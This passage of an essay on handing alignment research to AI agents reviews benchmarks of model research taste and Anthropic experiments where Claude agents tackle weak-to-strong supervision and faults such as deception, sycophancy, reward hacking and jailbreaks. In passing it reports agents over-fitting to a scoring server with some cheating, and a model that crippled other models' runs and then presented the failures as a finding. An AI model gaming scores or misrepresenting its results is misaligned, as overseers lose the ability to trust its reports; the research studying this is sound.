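so any score based only on the answers in those cases is the same for both. They differ when a thief fools the camera, and then H will report a diamond that has gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through proposals for favouring D, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each looked for a scenario in which H would win anyway. The report is therefore in large part a record of failed attempts, organised so that a new proposal has specific scenarios to survive.

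It remained unclear what it means for a network to know something, especially if the network's concepts don't match human ones. In its 2025 list, Anthropic still asked whether models know information they don't report when questioned. By then, the Alignment Research Center had moved to the more basic question of whether surprising facts about a computation always have checkable explanations. In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Eric Neyman stated a version of this idea as a conjecture.

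The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and a random circuit sends each of them to an output that also ends in *n* zeros with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ such cases, or roughly a thousand when *n* is 10. A circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence. Neyman conjectured that some fast program accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such cases, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. An AI can work on this without any view about what models know, though someone still has to judge whether the answer would help with the diamond problem.

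### Four ways to be hopeless

Nesov defended work with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades (with human effort)". The words in brackets limit his claim to work held back by a shortage of labour, which AI might fix. But people also call a programme hopeless because a known obstacle blocks it, its question has no clear meaning, or it is wrong. Extra labour doesn't automatically help with any of these.

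Kosoy describes her agenda as slow. She thought that progress had been good for the hours people had put in, and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole agenda. But she also thought that most of the work was still ahead and might not be done in time. If she is right, Nesov's argument applies directly to her agenda. She is not a neutral judge of this, but the agenda's problems are stated exactly enough that other people can check parts of it.

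A known obstacle is different, because a faster researcher only reaches it sooner. Kosoy gives the example of an agent at a terminal that earns a reward only when it enters a password of *n* + 1 bits. The agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion when *n* is 30, yet describing the terminal takes only about *n* bits. So no agent, however clever, can guarantee to learn every environment in a number of attempts that grows only modestly with the length of the environment's description. Kosoy responded by changing the goal, proposing to separate the structure of an environment, which an agent should learn, from arbitrary details like the password, which it can only find by chance.

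Garrabrant and colleagues had faced a similar choice. No reasoner can be computable, be consistent in the limit, and also become certain of every true general claim after seeing all its examples. They gave up the third requirement. An impossibility proof usually leaves a choice about which requirement to drop, and choosing well depends on knowing what the requirements were for. Nesov's argument therefore extends to blocked programmes, provided the agenda includes the obstacle and the reason for the original goal. Without these, an AI might waste its time on the impossible version or drop the one requirement that mattered.

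He explicitly counted deconfusion as useful work before the handoff. But if pointing an AI at a subject takes understanding, as he argued, then a question nobody understands won't direct it well. This is a good reason to work on an ill-posed question now rather than hand it over as it is. A partly deconfused question can still be useful if it comes with cases that any answer must get right, such as the two banknotes. The agenda should also allow that the question may have no answer, since a convincing demonstration that "correct beliefs about untaken actions" don't exist would be progress too.

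A false statement inside a sound programme does little harm if it is exact, as Kosoy's conjecture was. A programme that rests on a mistaken idea of what would help is much worse, and Nesov's argument doesn't extend to it. Clear definitions and good partial results would then help an AI go further in a useless direction, and in the earlier formula *W*₁ would be less than *W*₀. Under Nesov's post, one commenter asked whether the argument covered ideas like scanless whole brain emulation, which means recreating a mind without scanning the brain. The reply was that one still has to tell good ideas from bad ones, which Nesov's argument doesn't help with.

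A programme that its own researchers have abandoned as wrong can still be useful, because their reasons belong in the record of failed attempts. Arb Research also tracks work that "didn't pan out". A programme whose mistake nobody has found is harder to deal with, because its researchers may be unable to tell it from one that is merely slow. Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, for example, disagreed about its promise. One thought it underrated and suggested that its problems might be among the main things for large numbers of automated researchers to solve. Another liked its mathematics but thought safety work based on AIXI overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, and preferred agendas that rely on automating research.

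## How well AI models choose research directions themselves

The reviewers who disagreed about *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* were using research taste, the ability to tell which questions and proposals are worth pursuing. An AI without a research agenda has to rely on its own taste, and Nesov's argument is strongest if its taste is much worse than its ability to carry out research.

"Taste" covers several skills, and a researcher can have one without the others. One is judging proposals, as a lab head does when choosing which of ten to fund. Another is predicting results, such as whether a proposed method will beat the existing one. A third is generating ideas, and someone who writes ten proposals may be unable to say which is best. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. Most tests measure only one of these skills, and models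 do far better on some than on others.

### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the closest test of choosing between research agendas. It tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. A typical question described defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The defences scored well on benchmarks but then failed against new attacks, and the question asked what research would help. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

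Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues examined transcripts of the discussions and found that in 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal. The two most common causes were differences of judgement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

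Baig and colleagues built the test from cases where researchers were more likely to agree. When a researcher was strongly confident in a preference after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on 77% of them.

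Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, picked the researchers' favourite proposal 60% of the time. The other models did no better than guessing, with scores as low as 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs can score 40% or 60% by chance, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly ahead. It was also the only model that consistently improved when it had more time to think, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models most affected by the order tended to score worst, even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders.

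Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. For its overall score to be 60%, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. The models probably concentrated on how well each proposal answered its question, even though they had the same rubric as the researchers, which ruled this out. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

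Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this mistake would matter in a handoff. An AI that rates proposals by how closely they follow the brief could help carry out a good agenda, but it would be poor at noticing when an agenda focuses on the wrong question.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought the test didn't let the researchers or the models perform at their best. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Another commenter objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements but the models couldn't. A co-author conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

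That seems right, and it makes the result less damning for the models. A single researcher judging an ordinary pair of proposals would also agree with a colleague only slightly more often than chance. The models miss the clearer cases, on which experienced people end up agreeing. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so people may sometimes agree on the wrong one. The AI-written proposals were modeled on human-written plans for four months of experiments by one or two people, so the scores may not carry over to a question in agent foundations that could take decades.

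### Approving plans that can't work

A research proposal can address an important question with an experiment that couldn't answer it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect this flaw. Ho and colleagues took papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and used a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. ICLR reviewers had scored the papers for soundness. Ho and colleagues kept papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores. This left 1,099 proposals, with 641 counted as sound and 458 as unsound.

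Twelve models then judged the proposals. On average they approved 92% of the sound ones, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues prompted the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, approval fell to 20% for unsound proposals and 36% for sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything.

One way to compare the prompts is to average the share of sound proposals the models approved and the share of unsound ones they rejected. A model that approves everything or rejects everything scores 50%. The ordinary prompt scores (92 + 26) / 2 = 59%, and the strict prompt scores (36 + 80) / 2 = 58%. On average, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The best individual results were about 70%, from GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt and Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict one. Both models are now several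 releases old.

The conference's reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so some low scores may reflect faults that don't appear in the plans. To check this, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound. The test also deliberately leaves out importance, so a flawless experiment on an unimportant question would pass.

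### Learning taste from citations

Citations are a free and plentiful alternative to expensive expert ratings. In *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan, Yilin and yix ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they collected citations. They showed models summaries of two papers at a time, without the results, and asked which project to pursue or which paper would collect citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the models didn't have superhuman taste, but thought it would be risky to say that their taste was worse than a person's. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, asked whether a human researcher could score well on this measure, which is the obvious thing to check next.

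Models can learn to make this kind of prediction. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, rewarding only correct answers. In testing, they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 test pairs, training raised their best model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

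What the model learned carried over to some new situations. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, all newer than its training data, and 88.5% on predicting which of two ICLR submissions had better review scores. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved at judging physics papers, from 64.4% to 70.9%. This is good evidence that models can learn something about what a research community values.

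Citations are an imperfect guide to which research is worth starting. Abstracts usually report results, so the trained judge has information that nobody has when choosing a direction. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first, and that the fields they use are rather broad. Both limitations are especially bad for slow theoretical work. A good paper on logical uncertainty has few potential readers and may take decades to prove useful, so an AI trained on citations might learn to avoid the research that Nesov wanted to defend.

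### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas. The model wrote several ideas for the same paper, and the reward for each idea was the share of the others that the judge ranked below it. A panel of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, and to the panel members' own ideas 54.2% of the time. But in the second comparison the panel was judging its own members' ideas, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

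Experts' judgment of a research idea can reverse once someone has tried it. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that specialists in language processing rated a model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from other specialists. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours on an idea from either a person or a model, then write a short paper about the results. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing the source of the ideas. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their earlier advantage, and on several measures the human ideas scored higher.

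Current models are much better than the one in that study, so the size of the drop may be out of date. The drop is still a good reason to distrust any test that judges only the proposal, including *TASTE* and the trained judge. An idea may sound new because people who know the subject have already seen why it wouldn't work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar weakness when it tried newer models on its own work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited other models'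 output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as an important discovery about the models.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worrying if an AI must choose between a human agenda and its own.

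### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Models look much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and a computer scores the result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks, such as selecting the data on which to train a language model. Participants decided only which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI wrote and ran the code for all participants, so programming skill gave no advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip and was judged against the best human attempt at the same task.

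Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how little computing a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = (hours the expert needs to reach a score) / (hours the model needs to reach it)

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the average human attempt. That estimate is very uncertain, but its whole range, 1.15 to 4.37, is above 1. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

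The quality of the final results has grown much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 without speeding up. Models' speed at reaching a good answer has improved faster than their ability to find an excellent one.

If the faster trend continued and applied to AI research in general, the handoff could come early. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and they designed the tasks to be easy to check, with quick feedback. A model that makes a poor first choice on such a task can look at the score and try something else the same afternoon, while someone could spend a year on the wrong definition of "if I chose otherwise" without any similar sign that it was wrong.

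### Taste or just diversity

Perhaps an AI doesn't need much taste if it can try enough things. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers and strong students, suggest that the diversity of attempts may matter more. The arithmetic is on their side, at least in simple cases. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

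1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose a person with good taste has ideas that work 20% of the time and can try five of them. The chance of at least one success is 67%. An AI whose ideas work only 2% of the time would have an 87% chance if it could try a hundred.

This calculation assumes that the hundred attempts differ from one another. If they are all versions of one idea, they may succeed or fail together, which would keep the chance close to 2%. Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas suggests that they won't produce varied attempts on their own, though directed runs, in which people give each agent a starting direction, may help.

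The calculation also assumes there is a way to recognise a success, which in the Anthropic experiment was a score returned by a server. Suppose instead that a model has to find two sound proposals among a hundred, and makes mistakes at the average rates from *SoundnessBench*. With the ordinary prompt, it will on average approve 1.8 of the two sound proposals and 73 of the 98 unsound ones, so about one approved proposal in 40 is sound. With the strict prompt, it will approve 0.7 of the sound proposals and 20 of the unsound ones, so about one in 28 is sound. On fuzzy problems, extra attempts mainly make more work for whoever has to choose between them, though Wen and colleagues may well be right about outcome-gradable problems.

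### Whether judgement is catching up

How far AI models' judgement lags behind their execution depends a great deal on whether the problem has a score. When it does, Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments better than the experts did, so an agenda has no gap in judgement to fill once somebody has set the problem. On open safety proposals, Fable 5 scored 10 points above chance, a little over a third of the estimated 27 points above chance that researchers scored. Other models scored barely above chance. The gap between models and researchers is large, although people don't judge these proposals reliably either.

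AI models are improving quickly at work with a clear answer. Claude also improved by 13 points in five months at choosing the next step in a research project, in the Anthropic test reported by The Next Web. *TASTE* shows no such trend. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, even though they were among the best models at general tasks. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, the author who answered comments was unsure whether taste learned on checkable research would carry over to research that is hard to check. They suspected that models would already be much stronger if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark easily carried over to others.

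Labs could train models on safety proposals directly, as Tong and colleagues did with citations, but labeling the data would take a great deal of researchers' time. Going by the timings in their paper, Baig and colleagues needed about 90 hours of researchers' time for the ratings and discussions that produced 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. At that rate, matching the 720,341 pairs that Tong and colleagues used would take about 350 years of full-time work. A much smaller collection might still help, since Tong and colleagues found that each doubling of the data brought a roughly equal improvement. Training on these labels would teach a model the preferences of today's safety researchers, including any mistakes they share.

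## Experiments that gave automated alignment researchers a starting direction

Training a model to judge research proposals would take a lot of researchers' time, so it matters whether AI agents benefit from human direction at all. Two experiments in 2026 came close to testing this. Both compared directed runs, in which people gave the agents a starting direction, with undirected runs, in which the agents chose their own. The directed agents got much further in the April experiment, but a larger experiment in August found no difference.

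### Nine agents and nine vague directions

In the April experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model to teach a stronger one. Both were small open models, the teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and the student with 4 billion. The main task was to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents could train the student only on the teacher's picks, many of which were wrong. Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0 if the student does no better than its teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

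Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, since the two people were only tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test, and some of them cheated. But the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is too large for these factors to explain fully, particularly as the best method also worked on other tasks.

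Each agent got its own starting direction, kept short and vague on purpose. In Anthropic's two examples, one agent was advised to use interpretability tools and another to think about reweighting the training data. *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (Clark, 2026) quotes a third, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labels). The agents had to work out everything else themselves. A second team of nine, given no directions, improved more slowly and finished at a little under 0.69, almost triple the human score.

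The undirected agents did worse because they all settled on similar ideas. To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's work at each moment:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. If nine agents work in nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If seven of them crowd into one family and the other two each have their own, it falls to about 1 bit, and if all nine are in the same family it is 0. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents crowded into self-training and a few other families. The directed team stayed spread out.

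Unsurprisingly, nine copies of one model have the same first idea when given the same information, so they duplicate much of each other's work. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum, so agents working in nine different directions also have more to share with each other.

The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Some of the methods they found were very simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. If people had assigned only the directions they believed in, the agents would have missed some good methods. The people in this experiment seem to have contributed variety more than good judgement, and choosing topics at random from a list might have worked nearly as well.

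However, some of the difference between the directed and undirected teams could be chance, because there was only one team of each kind. The agents in a team read each other's posts, so one lucky discovery can improve the whole team's results, and nine agents don't count as nine independent trials.

### How much to tell an agent

A vague direction may help the agents, but a detailed one made them perform worse when Wen and colleagues tried it while developing the system.

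The researchers first gave agents a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a quick test, training in full, analysing the results and repeating. Agents without a workflow did better. When an idea depended on an untested guess, the workflow led agents straight to full training, while agents that could plan their own work tended to test the guess with a small experiment first.

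They also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and agents that worked from this pool made much less progress than agents with vague directions. Too many of the ideas were about self-training again, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this bias but did not remove it. Other ideas sounded principled but didn't work. An agent with a vague direction could change its approach after the first bad results, while an agent that had committed to a specific idea kept using computing time on it.

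These findings come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues didn't repeat the tests at full scale. Claude wrote the ideas behind the second finding, so the problem may have been the quality of those ideas rather than their specificity. Telling which explanation is right would take specific ideas from experienced people, which the August experiment had.

### A method that failed on a production model

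A method can also be too specific to the models an agent used to find it. When Wen and colleagues tried the best method on two new tasks, judging answers to maths problems and judging code, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at code.

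The harder test was on Claude Sonnet 4, with the training system that Anthropic uses for its products. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the more detailed account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method uses the untrained student's own leanings to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which was within the noise, because the untrained model's leanings on the new data were too weak to correct any labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those leanings badly, since they tried only one way of asking. A single trial of one method also isn't evidence that the others would fail.

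In August, agents did better when they worked on a production-grade model from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training datasets on a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the best dataset had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that agents should search directly on the model being aligned rather than start with a finished method from a smaller one. A direction such as "reweight the data" still makes sense on a new model even when an earlier formula for reweighting no longer applies.

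### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, later revised as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults to fix in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer to agree with the user, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and most runs included at least 150 attempts.

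Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. On each benchmark, the agents' result was the share of the distance to a perfect score that they had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a model that starts at 0.6 on three benchmarks and ends at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 has closed half the gap on two and none on the third. The ordinary average would be 33%, but the geometric mean is 0, so agents couldn't do well by neglecting a benchmark. The share of the gap closed by their best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how people measure its work.

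The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had spent at least a year on technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and specified the training objective, the data and how to generate it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, according to Anthropic, and the agents' best methods closed 85%. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, and the agents' figures are the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues sensibly decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

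The comparison that matters for Nesov's argument came next. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs on the same faults in which the agents chose their own direction. The directed agents received the researcher's complete proposal and three instructions:

1. Implement the idea faithfully first, fill in any details the researcher left open, and measure the result against the untrained model.
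2. Then improve on it by testing variations.
3. Use other ideas freely, and switch to a different mechanism if it clearly wins after the original idea has had a fair try.

The two groups of runs reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these.

In these runs all five agents on a team shared one idea, whereas the benefit in April came from giving each agent a different direction. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on jailbreaks that matched the April one more closely. They tested three kinds of team, seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each agent had a different one. The teams with no human idea scored highest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

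Teams with five different ideas were more varied at first. Their entropy started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of a run, all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of eleven consecutive attempts when ten belong to the same family.

### Why variety helped in April but not in August

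The two results could both be right, since the agents were in quite different situations. If they do conflict, the August result deserves more weight, because comparing 30 runs with 30 gives much better evidence than comparing one team with one.

In April, nobody had a good method to offer the agents. Most existing methods scored around 0.2, so the agents were unlikely to have chosen their favorite family of methods because it was known to work, and they lost a lot by crowding into it. In August, the published literature already contained methods that worked fairly well, and a team loses much less by crowding into one of those. A typical run reached four-fifths of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts, so the agents had little trouble finding a good place to start.

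The human ideas were also close to what the agents would have thought of anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model gave in. The agent paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones. An agent that could reach the central idea by itself within hours had little to gain from being given it.

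AI judges rated the human ideas as no more novel than the agents' winning methods. For sycophancy, the human ideas scored 36 out of 100 and the agents' methods scored 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. The researchers had read mostly the same papers as the agents, and they were writing for a contest in which a low-risk idea was probably the best choice. A researcher who had spent years on an unpopular approach might have contributed a more unusual idea.

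Chen and colleagues got two teams of agents to propose more unusual methods by rejecting any proposal an AI judge found unsurprising. The novelty of the winning methods rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking, and their scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs. On a separate safety audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. This filter applied to every proposal, whereas a human idea given at the start of a run stopped affecting the team's variety after about 20 attempts. The agents read a leaderboard of everyone's methods before each attempt, which may have made their proposals similar again. Repeating the instruction throughout the work would probably help keep an AI exploring an unusual direction.

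A rule can also do harm. Chen and colleagues restricted agents working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In 150 attempts, the agents closed 3% to 6% of the gap, compared with 23% when they could use any method. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large, and it fits the April finding that agents do badly when somebody prescribes the procedure. The 30 human ideas probably did no harm because the third instruction let the agents abandon them.

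### Human work that every run received

The undirected agents in August had plenty of help from people, who had chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress. Their brief defined the fault as a specific behaviour, named the benchmarks, and gave a one-line hint about how to improve on each one.

The choice of benchmarks made a large difference. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The team closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2% on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and made the model worse on another. Three larger teams, each given a different jailbreak benchmark, also improved on their own benchmark with almost no benefit on the others. Having the wrong target therefore made the agents' work nearly useless, whereas agents did just as well without a human idea as with one. This is some evidence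 that an agenda's description of the question and of what would count as an answer is more useful than its suggestions about method.

Every August run also began with a survey of the literature. Four AI "librarians" divided up the reading, which covered general training methods, methods for the particular fault, its causes and measurement, and recent related work. They wrote a short guide to reproducing each method, including its main insight, when it would or wouldn't help, and the settings to use. The agents could add entries as they worked. Directed and undirected agents read the same survey, so comparing them tests whether one more human idea helps agents that already have the published ones. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help".

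To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues removed some of them and ran the sycophancy task again:

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed in 150 attempts |
|---|---|
| Survey, web access and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and web access, no forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and forum, no web access | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

The last two rows differ only in the survey, and without it the score fell by almost nine points. Removing the forum lowered the score by about six. But each row is a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a run under the same conditions, the results varied by more than these differences. Agents without web access also scored six points higher than agents that had everything. Few people would conclude that reading the web is bad for research, so the six-point drop without the forum isn't strong evidence that the forum helps.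 It is plausible that the survey helped, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

The way agents receive earlier work may matter too. In April, Wen and colleagues found that agents made the best use of each other's findings when the system copied every finding into every agent's workspace. Giving agents a database to search worked less well, because they searched by keyword and found only what they already knew to look for. Someone who wants an AI to use an agenda should probably give it the whole agenda.

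The agents' proposals are better evidence that they relied on the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. So the agents that supposedly chose their own direction mostly took it from published work.

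### When nobody has published anything

Sycophancy is a popular subject, but an agenda in agent foundations may consist of a few papers and somebody's private notes. If the notes never become public, librarians can't find them. Even the agents that worked without a survey in August had human research to draw on, because Claude had probably learned about much of it in training. An AI that takes up a subject nobody has written about has no survey to read and no knowledge of earlier work on it from training.

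The August result therefore shows that *W*₁ and *W*₀ are about equal for one more idea in a crowded field. Neither experiment measured the value of the first written account in a field with no literature. That value is probably larger, given how closely the agents followed published work. The best evidence against this is that the undirected team in April nearly tripled the human score on a problem where existing methods were poor. Agents can evidently make progress without a good literature, at least when they have a score to improve.

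A summary of related work may not be enough to replace an agenda. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' proposals with human researchers' work and found that most models matched the researchers more closely in what they cited than in what they proposed. Giving the models more context did not close the gap. In blind reviews, the AI proposals scored 20 points below papers from 2026 on likelihood of success, but only 4 points below on presentation. Some of the models were much weaker than those in Anthropic's experiments, but the more capable models tested were no better at matching human ideas. If this holds for newer models, an AI that has read the relevant papers may still need someone to tell it what to try next.

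Agents outside Anthropic's experiments have also tended to settle on a few ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, though the models in such tests are now old. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, observes that automated research without outside direction tends to keep refining whatever works best so far. Its proposed system keeps a record of unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations, and refers every choice of direction to a program that represents one researcher's taste. That record resembles part of a research agenda, updated as the agents work.

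If agents follow published work this closely, the first agenda in an empty field could determine nearly everything they try, and they could carry its mistakes into their own work. This makes Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching bad ideas more serious than it looked in 2025. An agent working on sycophancy could find alternatives in dozens of other papers, but an agent in an empty field could not. An author who is alone in a field should therefore describe rival approaches as well as the favoured one, and say which parts are guesses.

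### Directions without a score

Both experiments used problems whose outcomes could be graded, which limits what they can show about the theory Nesov wanted to defend. The starting direction didn't matter much because the agents could use scores to correct a bad one. In August, an agent that started from a poor idea lost perhaps half an hour of training before it got a low score. The agents working on jailbreaks, and on a fault in which models hide their uncertainty, began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

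An agent that begins with the wrong definition of "if I chose otherwise" gets no such correction. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten faults with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge (the diamond problem). Bowkis and colleagues argue that on such problems people could become confident in a solution that doesn't work, even if no AI is sabotaging the research. The finding that agents don't need human guidance therefore can't be extended to agent foundations.

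The April finding in favour of vague directions doesn't carry over easily to research without a score either. "Think about reweighting the data" was enough because the agent could try twenty ways of doing it and keep whichever scored best. Given "Think about what an agent should believe about actions it won't take", the agent has to judge for itself which of its twenty answers to keep. An agenda for this kind of research may have to specify what a good answer must do, even if it leaves the method open.

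## What happened when AI took up unfinished programmes in mathematics

Mathematicians usually decide what a good answer must do before anyone has one. They state a conjecture exactly, and any valid proof or counterexample then answers it. In the second half of 2026, AI systems answered several famous questions of this kind, some of which people had worked on for decades.

| Problem | What people already had | Who chose the direction | What AI added |
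|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | A method that fell one step short | People chose the problem, and at OpenAI they also redirected the agents midway | The missing step and a full proof |
| Yang–Mills existence | Axioms, simpler cases and partial constructions | OpenAI, which has said little about how | A construction of the theory |
| Riemann hypothesis | A method that worked in a simpler setting | One mathematician, until Claude overtook him | A key idea and most of the detail |
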